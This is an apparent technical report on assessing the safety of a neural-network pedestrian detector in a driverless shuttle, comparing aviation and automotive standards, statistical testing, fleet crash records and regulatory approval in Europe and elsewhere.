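| Collect data requests | Nobody asks for winter images | State the season and time of day in each request |
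| Collect data | Recordings come mostly from the easiest street | Compare incoming data with the planned mix |
| Ingest data | Camera and lidar clocks differ by 0.1 s | Common time stamps; cross-check the sensors |
| Validate data | Duplicate images and missing labels stay in | Automatic checks before training |

The clock error shows why the early steps deserve attention. In 0.1 seconds, a shuttle at full speed moves 83 cm. If the team uses lidar to label the distance of people in the camera images, every label is wrong by that amount in both the training and test images, so the network may score well on the test while misjudging distances on the road.

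For each failure, the team multiplies ratings from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection to get a risk priority number. The missing winter images might get 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. If naming the season in each request cuts the likelihood rating to 2, the risk priority number drops to 126.

The number is only a rough guide to what to fix first. A deadly failure rated 10 × 2 × 3 gets 60, while a nuisance rated 4 × 5 × 5 gets 100. A team should review every high-severity failure, whatever its number. It also has to check that the remedies suggested in the template address the failures they are listed for. For example, the published remedy for late data at the ingestion step is to check data quality, which does not reduce the delay.

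Schmitt and colleagues concede that machine-learning engineers already know most of the remedies. They say engineers tend to apply these remedies after a model performs badly, whereas the analysis makes them look for failures beforehand. It also produces a record that safety assessors know how to read.

### Overarching Properties

The FAA and NASA are considering a different approach for software that the existing standards don't fit. Instead of following a prescribed process, a developer argues that the product has three Overarching Properties, which Paul and colleagues apply to neural networks in their runway-alignment study:

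- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the implementation that the definition doesn't require has no unacceptable impact.

Nothing here is specific to aircraft. For the shuttle, an argument for intent would have to show that both the requirements and the labels count someone on a mobility scooter as a "person". An argument for correctness would depend largely on measured results. Paul and colleagues require the data for qualifying the network to be logically independent of the data for developing it. They want this to work in both directions, because developers who know the qualification images may tune the network to them, and assessors who know the development images may judge it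 with bias.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show. In conventional software, an engineer can find a function that no requirement calls for and either show that it is harmless or delete it. A network has no separable parts to examine in this way, so Paul and colleagues instead list every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and require a mitigation for each, either in the component or further downstream. They reason that if every harmful behaviour has a mitigation, no part of the network can do unacceptable harm.

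The reasoning depends on a complete list, but the paper acknowledges in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove for systems in real environments. The paper's example also shows how easily intent can fail. The network is supposed to estimate both the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it, but the published requirements mention only the angle and set no limit on the error, so a network that gave no distance at all would meet them.

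The approach lets the developer choose the evidence, and Paul and colleagues expect the conventional parts of the system to keep following DO-178C and its companion documents. Because the approach is not limited to DAL C and below, they could try it on a DAL A function. It is still a research result for now, because no authority has approved a DAL A network on this basis.

### Evidence that serves both assessments

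A team that assesses one product by both methods can produce much of the evidence once.

| Evidence | Use for both? | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Records of data sources, labels and versions | Yes | Keep them detailed enough to rebuild each training run |
| Coverage of the ODD by the data | Yes | Describe the vehicle's conditions and the component's inputs separately |
| Robustness tests, such as noise, blur and tilt | Yes | The pass marks may differ |
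| Results on independent test data | Yes | Apply the stricter rule on separating the data |
| Comparison of the trained and onboard networks | Yes | Repeat it for each processor |
| Failure analysis of the training pipeline | Yes | Define one severity scale |
| Severity and risk ratings | No | An ASIL includes exposure and controllability |
| Proof of the required rigour | No | DAL objectives and ASIL methods need separate checks |
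| Approval of development tools | Partly | The test records carry over, the classification does not |
| Assurance argument or certification plan | No | Each answers to different rules |

Teams can often reduce the work of qualifying tools. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may need no qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. An automatic labelling tool, for example, may be exempt if people check every label it produces, but not if the team uses the labels unchecked.

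The table is written for a single product in a single setting. A supplier that sells the same camera network for a shuttle and for a delivery drone can reuse its procedures and many of its records, but it has to repeat the work on ODD coverage and robustness because people look different from above than from the ground.

### Whether process records reveal how a network behaves

The FAA objects mainly that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the deployed network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics are the model's precision on its data, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small input changes, and the completeness of the data. EASA is more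 concerned with avoiding delay and keeping the standard's scope broad.

The FAA has a good case for its position. Each step of conventional software development produces something that a colleague can read, so checking the process also means checking the product. Training produces a file of numbers that a colleague can't read in that way, and the same process does not always produce the same behaviour. When Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic trained pairs of networks in the same way, each network failed on some images that the other got right, and an assessor could not have identified those images from the process records.

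Test measurements are reliable only if the process that produced them was sound. If the labelling staff skipped half-hidden people in both the training and test images, a network that ignores such people could still get a perfect score, and an assessor would discover the problem only by reading the labelling instructions. If test images slipped into the training data, the measured miss rate would be too low, and an assessor would discover this only by checking the data records.

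The FAA's dealings with Collins Aerospace suggest that the two positions are closer in practice than in principle. Collins replaced a computationally heavy algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots with a small neural network. Its submission described the network and its ODD, the data and training procedure, and the test results, so the FAA saw evidence of both kinds before it agreed on how Collins could show compliance. This was an easy case, though, because the function is only advisory, at DAL D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage. Collins also had a conventional algorithm to supply the right answers, which developers of pedestrian recognition do not have.

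The committee calls its draft performance-based. Its presentation also states that a deployed model is software and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. For a network expected to miss some people, this makes sense only if "correct" means "within the permitted error rate", which must then be measured.

Whether direct measurement is practical depends on the target failure rate. If a function has to work once an hour and nothing else catches its errors, demonstrating the limit for a major failure, $10^{-5}$ per hour, with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, which a determined developer could record. A hazardous failure would need 30 million trials and a catastrophic one 3 billion. The cap at DAL C therefore falls roughly where direct measurement stops being practical, although the committee set it for lack of agreement. Above the cap, an authority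 would have to rely on process evidence most heavily for the failures that kill people, and that evidence is too weak to suffice alone.

The shuttle's makers should treat process records as support for their measurements, and should measure the network that runs on the vehicle. If they retrain it to recognise people in dark coats, their procedures and most of their data records remain valid, but the new network may miss people whom the old one detected, so they have to repeat the tests.

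## Testing the finished system and watching it in service

Once the network runs on the finished shuttle, the makers have to show that the whole vehicle meets the targets they set. Aerospace analysts and car engineers both return to the hazards they listed at the start, but check different things.

### How each method closes the assessment

In the final system safety assessment (SSA), an aerospace applicant supplies evidence for every failure condition in the functional hazard assessment (FHA). The table shows what applicants normally need under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's current circular on system safety.

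| Failure condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| No safety effect, or minor | A review of the design and installation, showing that the system is isolated from others |
| Major | For a system like one already in service, the same review plus a good service record; otherwise a qualitative analysis, sometimes with failure rates |
| Hazardous or catastrophic | A detailed analysis of each condition, usually part qualitative and part numerical |

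Applicants run ground, flight or simulator tests where they need to confirm what a failure does, but they rely on analysis for the rarest failures. If they cite the service record of a similar system, the FAA expects them to identify the differences and explain why the record still applies. The developers of a retrained network would struggle to do this because nobody can list how its behaviour differs from the old network's, even if the code is identical.

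ISO 26262 has two closing checks: confirmation reviews and safety validation of the complete vehicle. Confirmation reviewers check key documents that they did not write, such as the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). At ASIL D, they must be independent of the department that did the work.

The SSA is better at exposing a hazard that has no evidence, because every row of the FHA needs some. Safety validation is better at exposing a hazard that has no row, because a test driver may run into it on the road. The shuttle's makers need both, and for the network their closing review should cover four more points:

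- The installed network has the same parameters as the one they tested.
- Every row with a trigger other than a fault has a measured rate for that condition, including rows rated QM.
- The assumptions behind the targets hold on the real route. If trial runs show 20 people an hour stepping into the path instead of ten, the share that the network may miss drops from one in ten million to one in twenty million.
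- Someone from outside the team has looked for triggers that the worksheet lacks.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose that dangerous failures occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, the makers need a test so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

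$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For the shuttle's limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour, this comes to 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years for one vehicle running day and night. Any failure during the test increases the required time.

| Failures seen | Hours to show $10^{-7}$ | Hours to show $10^{-8}$ | Hours to show $10^{-9}$ |
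|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 300 million | 3 billion |
| 1 | 47 million | 470 million | 4.7 billion |
| 3 | 78 million | 780 million | 7.8 billion |

A good system can also fail the test through bad luck. A system with half the permitted failure rate would average 1.5 failures in the shortest possible test and has a 22% chance of finishing it without any. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%. The calculation assumes that neither the system nor its surroundings change during the test, which is rarely true of a driverless fleet.

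### What driverless fleets have shown

The largest published record comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that is about 18 million hours, or 6% of the driving time needed to show that the cars meet a limit of $10^{-8}$. Waymo runs more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities and added 50 million of those miles in three months, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. At that pace, the fleet would need another 21 years to complete the required hours, with no failures and no changes to the cars.

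The published crash comparisons test whether the cars crash less often than people do, which is an easier question. Waymo publishes its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent one made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, but it had to use Waymo's mileage figures and could not include other operators, which publish little or no mileage.

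| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Which Waymo crashes count | Those with a reported injury or an airbag deployment | Those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, judging by the written account |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives; injury crashes adjusted for under-reporting | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas |
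| Result | 82% fewer injury crashes; 95% fewer with a serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles); 81% fewer injury crashes |

The agreement between two different methods is good evidence that these cars crash less often than the average driver on surface streets in the same cities. Both comparisons leave out freeways, and the human average includes drunk and distracted driving. In the independent study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody on board, which helps explain the low injury rate. Teoh and colleagues caution that a vehicle is not necessarily safe just because it crashes less often than human drivers do.

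Pedestrians matter most for the shuttle. The independent study recorded only one pedestrian crash, so the true rate could be anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. Waymo's larger record is more informative, with 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93.

These results are still far from the shuttle's limit. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, which at 15 mph is about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour. That is about 300 times the shuttle's limit for missed pedestrians, although the two figures count different harms. A fleet can therefore prove that it has a lower serious-crash rate than human drivers long before it can prove a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour.

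Deaths are rarer, and the record is too short to show how their rate compares with that of human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) repeats a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It takes 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that a car matches the US average for 2013, which was about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them. If the count includes every fatal crash regardless of fault, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to compare fatalities.

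### Why a new aircraft cannot do the same

A car company can start gathering evidence before it has proved much about safety, because it can keep a safety driver behind the wheel at first and most failures end with a stationary car or a dented bumper. An aircraft has to meet its safety targets before it carries passengers. A few prototypes might fly 3,000 hours in a test programme. If no failures occur, this shows a failure rate below $10^{-3}$ per hour, which is the limit for a minor failure condition.

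Developers can gather some of the evidence by running a network on airliners already in service without connecting it to the controls. If 1,000 airliners each land 1,500 times a year, a runway network could process 1.5 million landings in a year. If it made no dangerous errors, that would show a dangerous-error rate below $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per landing. But it would not show what happens when the network steers, because each correction changes the images the cameras capture next.

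A small driverless operator is in much the same position as the aircraft maker. With ten shuttles each running 3,000 hours a year, it can show a rate of $10^{-4}$ per hour after one year.

### Testing the difficult moments

Most hours on the road are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing mainly the difficult moments. Ploeg and colleagues designed such a procedure for Singapore's road authority. Assessors record real traffic and break it down into events, such as a car starting to change lanes. They describe each scenario with numbers, such as speeds and distances, and estimate how often each value occurs. They then generate variations, favouring the rare and dangerous ones, and run them in a simulator. The vehicle must pass a design review and the simulations before assessors test it in a selection of the scenarios on the test track and the road.

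For the shuttle, suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a person in dark clothing against low sun. A sample of 10,000 ordinary encounters would contain about ten such people. If the makers instead simulate 10,000 of them and the network misses 20, its miss rate in that condition is 0.002. Its contribution to the overall miss rate is

$$0.001 \times 0.002 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

This is 20 times the network's entire allowance of $10^{-7}$, and the makers have found the problem without waiting for it on the road.

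An accurate result depends on knowing how often the condition occurs. If it actually occurs in one encounter in 200, the contribution is five times larger. The simulated glare must also affect the network as real glare does, which developers can check only by comparing simulated and real images of the same scenes. A scenario that nobody thought to simulate adds nothing to the estimate, however dangerous it is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) notes calls for a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop such tests and how far to trust the simulator.

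Engineers can also cause failures deliberately. Suppose that the shuttle's camera freezes once in 100,000 hours, and a monitor is supposed to notice and stop the vehicle. Waiting for natural failures would take centuries. If the makers freeze the image 3,000 times and the monitor reacts every time, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one freeze in 1,000. The rate of unnoticed freezes is then below

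$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

Three thousand short tests have replaced 300 million hours of testing, but the makers need a sound estimate of how often the camera really freezes, and the artificial freezes have to resemble real ones. For example, a monitor that recognises a perfectly still image may miss footage that repeats every few seconds.

Fault injection works less well for the network's own mistakes. Adding blur or noise to images shows how sensitive the network is, but the makers can't turn the result into a rate without knowing how often such images occur. They can switch off the network's output to check whether the radar brake stops the shuttle by itself, and they should do this in scenes that the network actually misses.

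### Counting what the developers already know

The 3/λ rule leaves out anything learned before the test, such as evidence of careful design or good simulation results. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but the assessor normally has to state a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate. Few people could justify one, and if the test produces no failures to correct a bad guess, that guess can determine the answer.

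In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes only a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that the rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\epsilon$. Zhao and colleagues then consider every distribution that fits the statement and use the one that gives the least favourable result. For a test without failures, this distribution puts the assessor's confidence $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the remaining doubt just above the claimed limit $p$. After $n$ miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below $p$ is

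$$C = \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting $C$ to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues apply this to fatal crashes, using the human rate as the limit and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. They calculated the results for 10% and 90%, and the other results follow from the same formula.

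| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | None |

The last row shows the weakness of the argument. Someone who is already 95% confident needs no test to claim 95% confidence, so the claim depends entirely on the source of that confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) optimistically notes that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. The arithmetic is correct, but the confidence has to come from evidence outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety channels without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. The shuttle's radar brake is such a channel, but it may miss people standing still, so 90% confidence in a very low rate would be hard to defend.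 Even with that confidence and a goal of $10^{-10}$, the shuttle would need 75 million hours instead of 300 million.

By the same theorem, a single fatality raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. With a fatality, the least favourable distribution is one in which a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it. The calculation also assumes that the chance of failure on one mile does not depend on the mile before. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the calculation to tests in which one failure makes the next more likely.

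### Reporting and monitoring after release

Aviation authorities learn about many problems before anyone is hurt. In the US, manufacturers must report specified failures, malfunctions and defects to the FAA, normally within 24 hours of establishing that one has occurred, and airlines also file reports. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may fly the affected aircraft without complying. Experience in service also changes the assessment rules. The FAA adopted *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its revised rule for large aeroplanes, partly to reduce the risk of accidents similar to past ones.

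US car makers also have to report safety defects and recall the vehicles. Since 2021, the road safety agency NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in June 2025 it raised the threshold for reporting minor damage. It does not require them to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most operators. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents because companies often reported the same crash several times.

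Crash reports omit the events that would be most useful to the shuttle's makers. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian but the radar brake stops the shuttle in time, no crash is reported even though one of the two channels has failed. The makers should record and investigate this failure, as an aircraft manufacturer does when a backup fails. The procedure that Ploeg and colleagues propose for Singapore would help, because operators would upload driving data to the authorities almost immediately.

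Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version, inputs and driving conditions for every decision a safety monitor makes. They show that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious calculation can give dangerously optimistic results. False alarms are hard to identify because if the shuttle brakes and nobody is hurt, the makers don't know whether it needed to brake. They have to reconstruct what would have happened if it hadn't.

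### An accident that exposed a missing hazard

Service experience can add cases to a hazard analysis, as the accident in which a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian shows. The taxi's software classified the impact as a side collision, and the designers had chosen to have the car leave the traffic lane after a side collision. That makes sense after a scrape with another vehicle, but they had not provided for a person under the car whom the software had lost track of.

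Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would stay in place after a similar collision. The company estimated that without the change, such an accident could happen again once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so further road testing on that scale would probably not have revealed the problem.

In the shuttle's worksheet, the missing row would be "moves after a collision", with "person under the vehicle" as the situation. Analysts can easily overlook it because they think of pulling over as a remedy rather than a function that can do harm. After an accident like this, the makers should add the row and then check every other safe response for similar assumptions, such as a clear path.

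Service can also expose a gap without an accident. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal data showed no construction-site incidents in Phoenix.

### When conditions drift

Suppose the shuttle's network misses one person in 10,000 by day and one in 500 under street lighting. If a fifth of encounters happen after dark, it misses about 4.8 people in 10,000 overall. In winter, when half of encounters happen after dark, it misses 10.5 in 10,000. The miss rate more than doubles even though every encounter is still inside the operational design domain (ODD).

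*CUBICS* (2026) proposes estimating a separate failure probability for each category of situation instead of one overall rate. The shuttle's makers can then recalculate the overall rate when the mix of situations changes. They also need to watch for changes that no category covers, such as a new type of electric scooter or a camera lens that gradually clouds. If the proportion of unfamiliar images rises, they should restrict the service until they know why.

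Assessors have to rely partly on judgement to decide how much old evidence still counts after conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, reject both keeping all of it and discarding all of it. In their example, a car with a good winter record moves into summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 failure-free summer ones. A shuttle that moves from summer into winter gets no such credit, because nobody has grounds to believe that winter is no more dangerous.

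### After a new model

Molloy and McDermid point out that a car's behaviour can change overnight when the manufacturer updates its software. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics, but it evaluates each new release separately before using it. If a fleet of Waymo's size changed its software every month, each version would accumulate about 1.1 million hours. With no failures, that would be enough to show a failure rate no higher than about $3 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour.

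Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an old version's driving record can count as evidence for a new version. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough to support the claim in the earlier example.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the old version started with strong evidence that it met the goal, while the grounds for believing the new one is as good are weaker. Even 80% may be too high for a retrained network. Suppose it misses 80 people in a test set where the old one missed 100. It is better on average, but if 30 of the 80 are wheelchair users whom the old network detected, it is much worse for them.

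The makers don't have to repeat the whole assessment after retraining. If the function, the route and the hardware stay the same, they can divide the work as follows:

| Part of the assessment | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Functions, effects and severity | Keep |
| Triggers in the worksheet | Review for new weaknesses |
| Independence from other channels | Check for newly shared data, labels or starting weights |
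| Miss rates in each condition | Measure again |
| Radar's miss rate for people the network misses | Measure again |
| Confidence thresholds in monitors | Set and test again |
| Conversion to the onboard processor, and timing | Test again |
| Injected power, camera and braking faults | Keep, unless the response depends on the network |
| Failure-free hours in service | Count only in part |

Retraining the network can change the radar's miss rate, which is easy to overlook because the radar itself stays the same. The earlier figure of 1% applied to the people whom the old network missed. If the new network mainly misses people standing still, who are also hard to detect by radar, the figure could be far higher. With only ten shuttles to gather evidence, the makers would do well to retrain rarely and combine several improvements in each update.

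## Assembling the safety argument and getting it accepted

The shuttle's makers now have a worksheet of hazards, a target for each one, and measurements that support some of the targets well and others hardly at all. Before the shuttle carries passengers, someone has to decide that this evidence is enough, and who that is depends on the industry and the country.

### Who decides

In civil aviation, the authority decides whether to approve a design before the aircraft enters service. The applicant writes a certification plan that lists the applicable requirements and proposes a means of compliance for each, such as a test, an analysis or an SAE guideline. The authority negotiates the plan, checks the results and issues a type certificate for the design. If the rules don't cover a new kind of design, the authority can write special conditions, as EASA did for small vertical take-off aircraft.

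*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) compares the two systems that car makers face. Under type approval, used in the EU, Japan and South Korea, an authority has to approve the design before anyone can sell the vehicle. China also controls access to its market in advance. Under self-certification, used in the United States and Canada, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets national standards. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, can investigate and force a recall afterwards. The makers of the shuttle would therefore need an authority's approval in Germany or China, but in the United States they would certify it themselves, although a state may still require a permit to run the service.

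No government approves a vehicle merely because it conforms to ISO 26262. Unless a rule invokes the standard, compliance is voluntary and a testing company's certificate is a private opinion. China's September 2025 draft rules for driver-assistance systems required compliance with the Chinese versions of ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, ISO 21448. The final rules take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

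*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers driverless vehicles, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment but leaves the choice of method open. For the more detailed analysis, it suggests failure mode and effects analysis, fault trees and STPA "or any similar process", without naming ISO 26262 among them. A team can therefore submit a combined assessment without first having to justify combining the methods.

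### What European approval would require of the shuttle

The EU regulation covers driverless vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, so it would apply to the shuttle. It deals with both functional safety and the subject of ISO 21448, which it calls "operational safety".

Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, but the EU regulation suggests a total of $10^{-7}$ deaths per operating hour, based on accidents with buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The shuttle's makers chose the same number but divided all of it among failures that could kill someone outside the vehicle, whereas the EU total must also cover passenger deaths. The regulation also forbids protecting people outside the vehicle less than those inside, which supports treating a single pedestrian's death as catastrophic.

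An authority can't confirm a death rate of $10^{-7}$ per hour by testing, since that would take 30 million hours without a death. Instead, its assessors make spot checks to establish that the manufacturer's argument is logical and that the vehicle contains the safeguards described. They test selected functions on a track and in traffic, and simulate faults in individual units. The manufacturer also has to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the risk is no higher than with a human driver. This requirement would stop the shuttle's makers from using a good average to hide poor results in low sun.

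The regulation also contains precise driving requirements, and the shuttle as designed would fail one of them. When a person who was already visible steps into the road, the vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to impact is at least

$$t = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\beta$ the assumed braking, $\rho$ the delay before braking starts and $\tau$ the time the brakes need to reach full force. For a vehicle with standing passengers and a pedestrian ahead, $\beta$ is 6 m/s², $\rho$ is 0.1 s and $\tau$ is 0.12 s. At 30 km/h this gives 0.85 seconds, or 7.1 m. The shuttle brakes at only 4 m/s², so it would need 8.7 m to stop even if it reacted instantly, and needs 13 m with its half-second delay.

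The makers could brake harder, but a false alarm would throw standing passengers more violently, and the team would have to rate that hazard again. The requirement also conflicts with the earlier split, which keeps the network at DAL C by limiting its braking to 2 m/s². With that limit, the radar brake would have to make every hard stop alone. The regulation does let a manufacturer depart from its parameters after documenting the assumptions and showing that no unreasonable risk results. Combining a lower speed near crossings with stronger brakes seems easier to defend.

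Approval would allow only limited sales, because the EU's exemptions for driverless vehicles, in place since 2022, cap registrations at 1,500 per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift the cap in March 2026, but only for automated valet parking. If one year's 1,500 shuttles each ran for 3,000 hours annually, together they could cause 0.45 deaths a year and still meet the suggested limit. National governments also keep the right to regulate local transport services, so the town's permission is separate from this approval.

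### One argument for two reviewers

A safety case is a written argument like the one ISO/PAS 8800 requires for a learned component, but it covers the whole vehicle. It starts with the top claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment, breaks that claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence.

This form suits a combined assessment because its claims are about the vehicle rather than the method. For example, an aerospace zonal analysis of the installation and ISO 26262 evidence about the shared data bus can both support the claim that the two brake channels will not fail for the same reason. The team doesn't have to convert DALs into ASILs, because each can support its own part of the argument.

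Two documents help with the contents of the safety argument. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. It lists topics that the argument has to address, including machine learning, maintenance and the behaviour of people nearby, and it requires an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a design process or a number of test miles. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. For example, if the shuttle's radar misses 3% of the people whom the network misses, instead of the assumed 1%, the indicator can show that a claim is false before anyone is hurt.

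ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. It brings together work that ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity standards cover separately. UL 4600 is therefore more useful for finding gaps in the safety argument, and ISO/TS 5083 for organising the engineering work that fills them. Neither includes aviation's probability targets or its rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so the team has to add them as claims.

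For the shuttle, the top claim might be that it causes fewer than $10^{-7}$ deaths per operating hour on its route and in its specified conditions. The table lists five claims that support this one and the objections to expect.

| Claim | Aviation reviewer | Car reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The worksheet contains the hazards that a careful search can find | Where are the combinations of failures across the whole vehicle? | Which driving situation does each rating assume? |
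| No single failure leads to a pedestrian's death | Both channels act on the same brakes and use one wheel-speed signal | Can the network's computer disturb the radar channel? |
| The two channels together miss at most one person in a billion | Nobody has measured this, and the network is only DAL C | How many unsafe scenarios are still unknown? |
| After a fault, the shuttle stops safely | What gets it off the tram tracks? | No objection, if it stops in the safest place it can reach |
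| The makers will notice when a claim stops being true | Who can ground the fleet? | Which software version does each record describe? |

Some of the objections are easy to settle by following the stricter method. The aviation rule is stricter for single failures, so a second brake circuit and a second speed signal would satisfy both reviewers. The first row needs more work but doesn't require a compromise, because the worksheet already has room for both kinds of rating.

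The third row is different because no test the makers can afford comes near supporting its figure of one person in a billion, which is the shuttle's limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour divided by ten encounters an hour. Better documents won't help, so the makers have to change what they claim, for example by cutting the speed near crossings or by starting with a supervised service and fewer encounters. A safety case is useful here mainly for making the unsupported number visible to both reviewers.

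A safety case can also leave a serious hazard unnoticed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. Anyone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. The most practical remedy seems to be to record the strongest doubt beside every claim, with the name of the person who accepted the answer, and to have the outside assessor add more doubts.

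### An automotive computer in an air taxi

Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, point out that limits on size, weight and power restrict the sensors and computers that a small aircraft can carry. Car suppliers build compact, powerful computers. Suppose an air taxi maker wants to use one developed to ASIL D for flight control.

The supplier probably developed the component for an assumed use rather than for one particular car. ISO 26262 allows this and calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier lists the assumptions in a safety manual, and the customer has to check that they hold. This manual is the best place to start, because a single assumption that does not hold, such as "the vehicle can stop within two seconds of a fault", can rule out the intended use immediately.

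A computer can meet the ASIL D hardware target for a car and still fail too often for an air taxi. Suppose it fails at $10^{-6}$ per hour in total, and its safeguards catch 99.5% of failures and shut it down. Only the remaining $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour counts towards the ASIL D target of $10^{-8}$, because a car that loses its computer is assumed to stop. In the air taxi, a shutdown means the loss of flight control. This happens at nearly $10^{-6}$ per hour, which is nearly 1,000 times the limit of $10^{-9}$ for a catastrophic failure in EASA's "enhanced" category.

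With two such computers, the chance that both fail independently in a one-hour flight is about $10^{-12}$. But if 5% of failures are common to both, the rate is

$$0.05 \times 10^{-6} = 5 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is 50 times the limit. The shared fraction would have to stay below 0.1%, and that is hard to believe of two identical boxes running the same software. The aircraft needs a backup of a different design. It also needs a way to catch wrong commands that the computer's own safeguards miss, since those alone exceed the limit fivefold.

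The supplier's failure rates may not hold in an aircraft. A car driven 300 hours a year accumulates 4,500 hours in 15 years. An air taxi that flies 2,000 hours a year passes that total after 27 months, and after that the supplier's figures may be a poor guide to failures from worn solder joints and connectors. Vibration and temperature also differ. Cosmic radiation flips more bits in memory at higher altitudes, although this matters far more for airliners than for air taxis, which cruise lower.

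| Supplier's evidence | Use in the aircraft | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| List of failure modes and rates | Good starting point | Rates for the flight profile; shutdowns counted as failures |
| Environmental tests for cars | Partial | Tests to DO-160, the aviation standard, for pressure, lightning and strong radio fields, among others |
| ASIL D software records | Partial | DO-178C data, including traces from requirements to code and independent checks |
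| Chip design and verification records | Partial | DO-254 data, or a justification for using a commercial chip |
| Evidence that programs on a shared processor don't disturb one another | Partial | Worst-case timing with the aircraft's own software |
| Service record in cars | Supporting only | Proof that the use was similar and that owners reported the faults |

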